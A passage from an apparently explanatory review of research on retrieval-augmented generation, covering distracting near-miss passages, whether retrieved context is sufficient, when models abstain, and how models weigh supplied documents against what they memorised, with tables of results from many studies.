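2. put the question and the passage into a prompt that tells the model to answer from the documents, not to use its own knowledge, and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the documents lack the answer.
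3. read off the probability that the model's answer begins with the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", and subtract it from 1.

The model doesn't have to write anything, so the test is cheap.

One of their questions asks which film has Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The reference answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The irrelevant passage says that many people mistakenly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Llama-3.3-70B gave "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.957, so the passage's distracting effect on it is 1 − 0.957 = 0.043. The effect was 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, which gave "NO-RESPONSE" almost no probability. When the researchers placed the same passage after the gold one and asked for an answer, Falcon-3-3B named *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

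Large models can be distracted too. Another question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. A search returned a passage about a later English version that began on the same channel in September 2007. This passage scored 1.00 on all seven models in the study, including the one with 70 billion parameters. In general, much the same passages distracted the different models.

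A high score does not prove that the passage caused the answer. A model may answer from memory despite the instruction, or may be bad at abstaining. Falcon-3-3B often ignores the instruction, and a passage about airbag patents scored above 0.99 with it, though three of the larger models almost entirely dismissed the same passage. Falcon did react to the content in the Nelson example, where a passage about his other film songs scored only 0.34. Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that a model's general readiness to answer would affect them all equally. The score also depends on exact wording, since a model that declined with "The documents do not mention this" would count as distracted.

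The check in the first step can also fail. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have valid answers that the dataset does not list, and a passage containing one of these answers would be wrongly classified as a distractor.

### Four kinds of written distractor

Search does not turn up a good near miss for every question, particularly in a small collection. Amiraz and colleagues therefore also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four kinds:

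- *Related topic*: a passage about something close to the question that doesn't contain the answer, such as the birth date of Lincoln's son.
- *Hypothetical*: a passage in which circumstances are different and so is the answer. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth wedding anniversary, the example is a passage about couples in ancient Rome going on a week-long hunting trip.
- *Negation*: a wrong answer together with a denial. One example calls it a common misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
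- *Modal statement*: a wrong answer with a disclaimer that it is uncertain, such as a passage about how the Pyramids "may have been built".

The categories overlap in practice. The researchers class the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage as a modal statement, although it flatly denies the claim.

Of the four types, related-topic passages distracted Llama-3.1-8B the least, while modal statements and negations distracted it the most. This fits the idea that a near miss misleads by putting a candidate answer next to the question's own words. On this account, a negation misleads because the model picks up the candidate and overlooks the "not", while a related-topic passage contains no candidate to pick up. *Sieve and Sage* (2026), which proposes a filter for distracting passages, also reports that standard models often overlook negations, and attributes this to their reliance on shared words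 and on memory.

Real search results were more distracting on average than any of the written kinds. But for about 48% of the questions, the most distracting passage came from a source other than the best search method. One such source was a modified search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector to look for passages close to the question but far from the answer.

### Accuracy with the gold passage present

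In the experiments so far, the irrelevant passage was the only one in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues next paired it with the gold passage on Natural Questions. They called a distractor hard if its distracting effect on the model being tested was above 0.8, and weak if it was below 0.2. They tried both orders of the passages and averaged the results, because models attend unevenly to different parts of a prompt.

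| Model | Gold only | Gold and weak distractor | Gold and hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
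| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

(The last column, in percentage points, is calculated from the others.)

Every model lost more from a hard distractor than from a weak one, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost almost 6 points. This is good evidence that the score predicts a passage's effect under a different prompt, when the right answer is also available. Comparisons between models are less certain, because a passage that counts as hard for one may not count as hard for another. The true losses may be larger, since a response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, even beside a wrong one.

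### Why a better search can supply worse distractors

Many RAG systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Amiraz and colleagues reranked the top 20 results and measured the distracting effect of irrelevant passages at each position. With or without the reranker, irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting than those further down. Those in the top five positions were more distracting with reranking than without it.

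Retrievers and rerankers both rank passages higher when they look as if they answer the question, so an irrelevant passage that stays near the top after reranking has been selected twice for resembling an answer. The features that got it selected, such as the right names and a date in the right place, also mislead the model that writes the response.

Reranking can still help, because it also brings relevant passages to the top. In the same paper, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, before any extra training, were both more accurate with the reranked top five than with the original top five, by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.2% to 50.7%. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but all six are gains, so the benefit of the relevant passages appears to outweigh the harm from the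 extra distraction.

Supplying more passages helps less reliably. In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, when passages came from a keyword search, the chance that at least one contained the answer rose from 30% with one passage to 67% with ten. Llama 2's accuracy rose only from 20.1% to 24.5%, though the 15-token limit probably lowered these scores. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer model, Llama-3.1-70B, on a set of web questions called CRAG. As the number of web pages increased from zero to 50, the share of questions answered somewhere in the pages rose to 80%, but the model's score levelled off after about ten pages. Longer prompts are harder for models to use even without near misses, so distraction is probably only part of the reason.

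### Training on hard distractors

One remedy is to train the model with distracting passages. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and smaller numbers from two other datasets, using equal parts top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. The trained model did about as well with random passages as a similar model trained and tested without passages. On Natural Questions with Google's top result, it scored 45.7%, while Llama-2-70B without this training scored at most 42.4%.

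Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training data. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and built three training sets with five passages per question. The first set used the top five search results, and the second used the reranked top five. In the third, half of the prompts had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages found by any of their methods, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with and without a relevant passage, after training on the second or third set.

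| Question set | Relevant passage in prompt | Untrained | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| | Yes | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | No | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| | Yes | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | No | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| | Yes | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQuestions | No | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% |
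| | Yes | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Nearly all the benefit of training with hard distractors came on prompts with no relevant passage. When the prompt did contain a relevant passage, training with hard distractors still beat no training, but on Natural Questions and PopQA it scored 3 to 4 points lower than training on ordinary reranked results. The drawback was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored best with hard distractor training on three of the four question sets when the prompt contained a relevant passage.

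Whether this training is a remedy depends on what the system is for. When none of the five passages is relevant, a right answer has to come from the model's memory. The training prompt did not mention abstaining, so the model was learning to ignore the passages and answer anyway. Its right answers would count as correct under Joren and colleagues' rule, which lets a model use its own knowledge, but as missed abstentions under Adlakha and colleagues' rule. The model failed to give the reference answer to 68% of the Natural Questions prompts without a relevant passage. A developer who wants it to decline in such cases would need to train it on examples of declining.

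Kachuee and colleagues' method, PrismRAG, builds its distractors from the gold passage. A language model changes the names, places or dates in the passage, and rewords the question so that both versions seem to answer it. A language model given another prompt then grades each result from 1 to 5 for how confusing it is, and the researchers keep only those graded 4 or higher. The model being trained receives the altered passage alongside the original. About a quarter of the 10,342 training examples are of this kind. The others teach the model to write a plan before it reasons and answers.

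They scored each response as accurate, hallucinated (inaccurate or misleading) or missing, and defined factuality as the accurate share minus the hallucinated share. Across 12 question sets, the average for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. Scores fell noticeably on two sets, from 83% to 71% on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA. All but one of the sets had only 100 questions, so a change of a few points on any one of them means little.

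It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the distractors. On CRAG, the full method was accurate on 62.1% of questions and hallucinated on 22.9%, compared with 59.3% and 23.2% for the model trained without distractors. With the distractors but without the planning examples, the figures were 62.4% and 23.2%. Subtracting hallucination from accuracy gives this last model a factuality of 39.2%, the same as the full method's, but the paper lists 36.1%. One of the figures must be wrong, so the planning examples either raised factuality by 3.1 points or did not raise it at all.

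Another limitation of PrismRAG is that its distractor examples always include the gold passage. They teach the model to choose between two passages but give it no practice with prompts that contain only distractors. The hard training set of Amiraz and colleagues does include such prompts.

Filtering passages before the model reads them avoids retraining but has drawbacks. Yoran and colleagues used an entailment model to discard passages that did not support the generated answer, and the system then fell back on the answer it gave without retrieval. This stopped retrieval from making answers worse, but it also discarded many useful passages. Gao and colleagues found that filtering long prompts helps mainly by making them shorter. When they removed near misses, performance recovered substantially only once almost none were left, as the attention formula predicts.

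### Larger and newer models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They added either a random document or a near miss written by a language model for the question. The table below covers three question sets that involve retrieved documents. Each cell gives the scores with no distractor, with a random document and with a near miss.

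| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |

Near misses usually lowered scores more than random documents did, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and less than 2 on SealQA, while OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 5 on MultihopRAG and 23 on SealQA. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on MultihopRAG, where the random document lowered its score far more than the near miss did. The written near misses may also be more misleading than anything a search would return, so these figures are a poor estimate of losses in a working system.

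On prompts with distractors, accuracy fell as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Tools such as search and a calculator raised the models' scores on clean prompts but lowered them when there were distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a distractor misleads a model at one step, the error carries over into later ones.

Their results on training are less encouraging than those of Amiraz and colleagues. Ordinary training on examples with distractors cut Qwen3-4B's average score on prompts with near misses from 24.6 to 16.7 across 11 tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying them, raised the average to 31.5 when it rewarded only right answers, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded picking out the helpful information. Most of that improvement came on tasks other than retrieval. On each of the three sets in the table, the model trained with the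 second reward scored only about 3 points higher than the original model.

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other models in the table also date from 2025. The closest evidence for the newest models comes from a test in which Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the articles that contained the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to about half of the Natural Questions in this test. Its search results presumably included many related passages that did not answer the question, but we cannot tell from the error count alone whether a wrong answer came from one of these passages or from the model's memory.

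## On-topic passages that do not settle the question

The most harmful near misses contain a wrong answer that a model can copy. Many other search results are on topic but contain no answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page closely matches the question but does not answer it, while a passage that places room 404 at CERN does. *Sufficient Context*, which Rashtchian and Juan wrote with other Google researchers, defined this difference and measured what models do when the passages lack the information needed to answer.

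### Sufficiency and entailment

Joren and colleagues define a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to $Q$, so if $Q$ asks for a birthplace, $A'$ must be a location.

Entailment is a narrower test than sufficiency. An entailment model takes a candidate answer $A$ and checks whether the context supports the claim that $A$ answers $Q$, while a sufficiency test checks only whether the context supports some answer. Passages that entail a given answer are therefore sufficient, but sufficient passages may support a different answer, as when the reference answer is about one person and the passage is about another with the same name. A system in use has no reference answer to check, but it can test sufficiency before the model writes anything.

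Suppose the question is where Bob was born. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer it, because people are often born somewhere other than their mother's birthplace. If the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context becomes sufficient. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a link between them.

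Another of the paper's questions is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a second sentence, that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, makes it sufficient because no train runs from Texas to France. This example is less clear-cut than Bob's. Under a literal reading of the formal definition, the first sentence alone would be sufficient, because France is a plausible answer. It is excluded by a further requirement that the answer be definitive, which also makes contradictory passages insufficient. The second sentence helps only readers who already know where Marseille is, and the definition does not specify how much general knowledge to assume, so careful people could label the same case differently.

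Joren and colleagues deliberately count a false passage as sufficient if it supports an answer, because a system in use cannot look up the correct answer and reference answers are sometimes wrong. A sufficiency check will therefore not catch a false document. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the right answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one and counted abstention as the only correct response. By the definition above, the altered passage is sufficient and a model that answers from it is faithful. Instructions to abstain worked well on Setiawan's small models when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. This failure is unsurprising, because a model can detect the change only by comparing the passage with what it learned in training.

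### How well a model can judge sufficiency

To label thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a rater. The prompt contains the question, the passages, a date and one worked example. It tells the model to

1. list the smaller questions that someone would have to settle first, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic,
2. answer them one at a time,
3. output 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't.

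The question in the worked example is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the passages, the British Railways Board published the book and existed from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

The researchers compared the rater and four alternatives with human labels on 115 cases.

| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a worked example | No | 93.0% |
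| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% |

The test is small, with only 115 cases. An accuracy of 93% means 107 right and 8 wrong, and sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of about 87% to 96%. The worked example accounts for a difference of seven cases. The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient, and that Gemini misclassified four of these and four of the insufficient ones. The entailment model missed 17 of the 62 sufficient contexts, as one would expect from a test tied to a single answer.

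The 115 test cases included questions from FreshQA but none from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, which the rater also went on to label. Each MuSiQue question combines two to four linked facts. Joren and colleagues used only the questions that MuSiQue's makers class as answerable from the supplied text, yet the rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. Shortening the passages to 6,000 tokens explains little of this, because the share was about the same at 10,000. Either the supplied text does not support answers to many of these questions, or the rater loses track of long chains of facts. This makes every result that depends on its MuSiQue labels less certain.

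Chen and colleagues later ran the same prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with harder cases. They built pairs that match one question with sufficient and insufficient passages, or one passage with an answerable and an unanswerable question. Their score is the share of pairs in which the rater scores the sufficient case higher, with ties counting as half. For a rater that only replies yes or no, this equals its average accuracy on the two kinds of case, so it can be compared with Gemini's 93%. Luna averaged 78.4% across six question sets, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.0%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

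Luna is the newer model, so the cases probably explain the difference. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, Chen and colleagues counted how many of each question's words appeared in the passage. This method scored 99.3% at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 57.3% when annotators had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself. A test with unrelated questions can therefore make almost any method look good.

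### Whether passages make models abstain less

Joren and colleagues reported that three leading models of 2024 abstained less once they had passages to read:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

They suggest that any context makes a model more confident, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, and the other figures presumably do too. FreshQA asks about facts that change, so abstaining without passages is reasonable. Its passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6% of them. By that standard, Gemini abstained slightly too rarely with passages and the other two abstained too often.

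The prompts may also have contributed. The published prompt for answering with passages does not mention abstaining. The only published prompt without passages, which belongs to the paper's fine-tuning experiments, instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. If the large models received similar prompts, part of the fall came from removing that instruction.

When the context was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude abstained more often than Gemini and GPT-4o and gave fewer right answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers all the questions, and the second covers only those for which retrieval fell short. Those questions are likely to be harder, so the passages themselves probably caused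 less than the full 56-point rise.

Newer models have shown the opposite pattern. In the *DeclineCraft* experiments, Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models about features added to *Minecraft* after the date of the wiki pages they could search. Some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 40 configurations. The average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without passages and 56.4% with five, and the increase was significant in 38 configurations. With passages, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions, 97.3% compared with 90.6%.

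One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides; the answer is 4. Without passages, Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8, and with passages it abstained. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which makes it easy to see that copper is missing. Part of the overall rise in abstention came from models that stopped denying that the item exists, but the rate still rises from 49.5% to 70.2% if such denials count as abstention.

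*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for scientific groups, reports an even larger effect but treats it as a fault. Placing five retrieved abstracts in the prompt raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% on Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% on Qwen3.8. The models treated a value's absence from the abstracts as evidence that they couldn't answer, and they scored lower than they did with no passages.

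These results conflict less than they seem to. *DeclineCraft* measures abstention only where no answer is available, and its prompts tell the model to decline whether or not passages are supplied. The 2024 figures mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and possibly prompts with different permissions to decline. *DeclineCraft* therefore better tests whether passages make models overconfident, and in its results they mostly did not. But an abstention rate of 56.4% still means many missed abstentions, and the rate was not significantly linked to a model's size or release date. The experiment covers one video game and mostly small and mid-sized models, so the strongest systems could behave differently.

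### Searching again

A system can also respond to insufficient passages by searching for more. Google has built a product that does this. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* illustrates it with a question about the server used in "Project X". The project's documents give only a server ID, so the system has to search a second database for the server's specifications.

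Searching again helps when the missing fact is somewhere in the collection, but otherwise it brings in more on-topic passages that lack it. Thakur and colleagues let each model judge whether its passages were sufficient and request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

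The extra rounds may not themselves be the cause, since supplying ten passages at once instead of five also lowered correct abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7% across the 11 models tested both ways. More passages mean more chances that one will resemble an answer, like the distracting passages that search engines rank highly.

### Passages that cover part of a question

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a passage that answers most of a question from one that answers none of it. To avoid this, *CLADE* (2026) sorts passages into those that name the answer, those that give only the family it belongs to, and those that give neither.

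Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of a question separately. One user asks whether a visa applicant must pay the British health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. In one version, the supplied text addresses the payment and the family members but not whether healthcare is free after paying. A reader might easily conclude that healthcare is free for everyone.

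When told only that the text was reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts it did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. The rates dropped to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began withholding answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover.

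The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. A model gave 6.5 as the score needed in an English test when the material had only "most programmes require 6.5". An unqualified "no" was likewise based on "many job sites prohibit bots". A stronger judge model found such added claims in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

Mohammadi's study has only 30 cases, all written by one person, so it can't show that an extra sentence of instruction solves the problem. The 12 open models that Chen and colleagues tested had a similar instruction and still answered at least 40% of the questions they should have declined. Mohammadi's texts were also short and written around a known gap, which probably made the gap easier to notice than it would be among many search results.

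### Right answers from insufficient context

Models often answer correctly even when the passages do not contain enough information to answer the question. The 2024 models did so in 35% to 62% of the cases the rater had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues read such cases and listed eight explanations.

In three of these cases, the model answers correctly by luck. It has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States has a total eclipse this year, and a fair chance when it must say which of two bands has more members. It can also guess what an ambiguous question means. When asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of the film *King of the Mountain*, the model may happen to pick the one the question's writer had in mind.

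In other cases the model supplies information that the passages leave out. The passages may establish that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Or they may list the actresses in *Claudine's Return* without their roles in *Married... with Children*, so that information has to come from the model's training. Sometimes the model can produce the whole answer from its training, without the passages.

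Under the last two explanations, the label may be wrong. One question asks how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year, which requires comparing long lists of winners. If the lists are complete, the context is sufficient by the paper's definition, and the rater failed to work through it. The eighth explanation is that the rater, or the model that graded the answers, made a mistake.

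Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, although some correct answers remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without passages. They do not report how often each explanation applied.

A rule of always abstaining on insufficient context would discard all of these answers, but not all are worth keeping. Lucky guesses are not, while answers that the rater mislabelled are worth keeping under any policy. Answers drawn from the model's memory are good if the system is allowed to use that knowledge, but under the stricter rule of Adlakha and colleagues, the system should have abstained. The range of 35% to 62% is therefore a strong argument against the rule for a general assistant, but a weak one for a tool that must answer from its documents.

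### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues propose a compromise they call selective generation, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

The method for measuring confidence depends on the model. Open models answer each question 20 times and are asked five times whether an answer is correct. That much sampling would cost too much with commercial models, so they instead give their two most likely answers with a probability for each. FLAMe, which is cheaper to run than Gemini, labels whether the context is sufficient to answer the question.

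A logistic regression then combines the two signals. If $c$ is the confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the answer is right has the form

$$f(c,s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

Past answers marked right or wrong determine the three coefficients. The system shows the model's answer if $f(c,s)$ is above a threshold $\theta$ and abstains otherwise. It can therefore show a confident answer even when the context is insufficient. If $\beta_2$ is zero, the sufficiency label has no effect, and if $\beta_2$ is very large, the system almost always abstains when the context is insufficient.

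Raising $\theta$ lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and should raise selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. In an invented example, a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it answers only the 70 with the highest scores and gets 49 right, selective accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and wrong answers fall from 40 to 21, but the user loses 11 right answers. A much larger loss might be acceptable in a medical tool, while a tool for creative writing might answer everything.

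Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10% over confidence alone for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The gains varied with the share of questions the model answered. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained more than 10% when it answered the fewest questions, and Gemini gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them.

For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted coefficient on sufficiency was zero, and the two curves were identical. Gemma got 18.4% of these questions right. Joren and colleagues reason that when a model is nearly always wrong, its confidence already predicts most of the errors. Sufficient passages also do little for a model that can't combine them.

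FLAMe's labels may also be part of the reason. FLAMe can read only a limited amount of text, so the researchers cut the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. If the sentence naming the director of *Parasite* falls in one chunk and his birth year in another, neither chunk is sufficient alone, and the method wrongly labels the context insufficient. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts in this way.

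Chen and colleagues tested a filter without the confidence signal, using their own sufficiency scorer, RINSE, to decide whether to call the 12 open models at all. The average share of insufficient cases answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE had ranked cases better than GPT-6 Luna did on average, so even a fairly good scorer blocks many questions that the passages do answer, a problem that selective generation is meant to avoid. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) instead uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the passages are sufficient.

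### Training on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to train models to abstain. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of a set of 2,000 questions with passages. The first version kept all the original answers. The second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". The third made the same replacement for 400 questions whose context the rater had labelled insufficient.

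Training mostly made right answers more common, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In slides for a 2025 conference, Joren and colleagues report that abstention fell below the level of the untrained models. In the paper's introduction, they report that it rose for Mistral, while right answers became less common. The two statements may refer to different baselines. The researchers did not recommend the method.

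The training was unlikely to work as designed. Replacing answers at random teaches a model to say "I don't know" 20% of the time, but not when to say it. The third version improves on this by replacing answers only where the context is insufficient. However, only 44% of the questions in the HotpotQA data had sufficient context, which leaves about 1,120 of the 2,000 without it. The researchers changed 400 of those, so about 720 examples still trained the model to give answers that the passages didn't support. Training was also unstable, with very different results from one saved version of a model to the next, and the researchers kept the version with the most right answers, which favours models that answer more often.

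Other training methods raise abstention, but the three models trained to abstain in the *Minecraft* experiments also declined more questions that they could have answered. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because such training usually rewards a model for right answers and for abstaining where it would have been wrong. A model can earn that reward by learning which questions it knows the answers to, whatever the passages contain. It would then answer from memory when the passages are insufficient and decline when they contain a fact it never learned, even though retrieval is meant to supply such facts.

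## Answers from memory instead of the passages

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on both the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The weights hold the model's parametric knowledge, or memory. When a fact in the prompt conflicts with this memory, the model may still answer from memory, and the finished sentence does not show which source the fact came from.

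Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. Without a document, it answered 20 mg. With the right document, it answered 30 mg, which is correct. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 12 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. Checking that answer against a reference would show that it was wrong. If the model had remembered the correct dose, its answer would have passed that check, and only comparing it with the document would have shown that the document did not support it.

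If the passages agree with the model's memory, the answer doesn't show which source the model used. Reliance on memory becomes visible later, when someone updates the document and the model keeps giving the old answer. If the passages contradict the model's memory, the answer shows which source the model followed, so most experiments use contradictions. If the passages don't contain the answer, a definite answer has to come from memory, a guess or a misreading of related material. Such answers are often right, so a grader who checks only correctness will not notice that the passages didn't support them.

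### When a passage contradicts memory

Early experiments with passages that contradict a model's memory seemed to give conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues later used fluent, newly written passages that argued for a false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. The usual explanation, also given in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, is that swapping only the name makes the passage incoherent, because the rest still describes the original person. The later study also used newer models, which may account for some of the gap.

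ClashEval measures errors in both directions. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers made several false versions of each document, from subtle to absurd. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

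| Model | Memory right, document wrong: followed document | Memory right, document wrong: kept memory | Document right, memory wrong: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |

(In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.)

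These models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document had the right one, but they were much more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one from the document. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 60% for the second error, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had rates that high.

Models followed a false document less often when its claim was far from the truth, and when they had given their own answer a high probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed documents less when prompted to use reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere to them strictly.

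Newer models defer even more readily to a plain statement. Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the facts were obscure, and the models may not have learned some of them, but four of the five models tested still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time on the best-known third. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

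Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They used only advanced questions on psychology, economics and health that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Although the models knew the answers, in most cases they chose a false one when a document supported it. Only about a third of the responses in the multiple-choice tests mentioned any conflict.

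Models seldom answer from memory when the supplied passage is clear and plausible. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context sways models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for RAG because retrieval is supposed to keep changing facts up to date.

### FaithEval's three tasks

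*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,900 test questions built around three kinds of faulty context. A language model wrote or altered the texts, and every prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the context.

- *Unanswerable* (2,400 questions): the altered text no longer contains evidence for the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009, but the text gives these figures only for 2015. The prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" in such cases.
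- *Inconsistent* (1,500 questions): the original text appears with an altered copy that supports a different answer. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. The expected reply is "conflict".
- *Counterfactual* (1,000 questions): an invented text supports a false answer to a school science question, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The false answer counts as correct.

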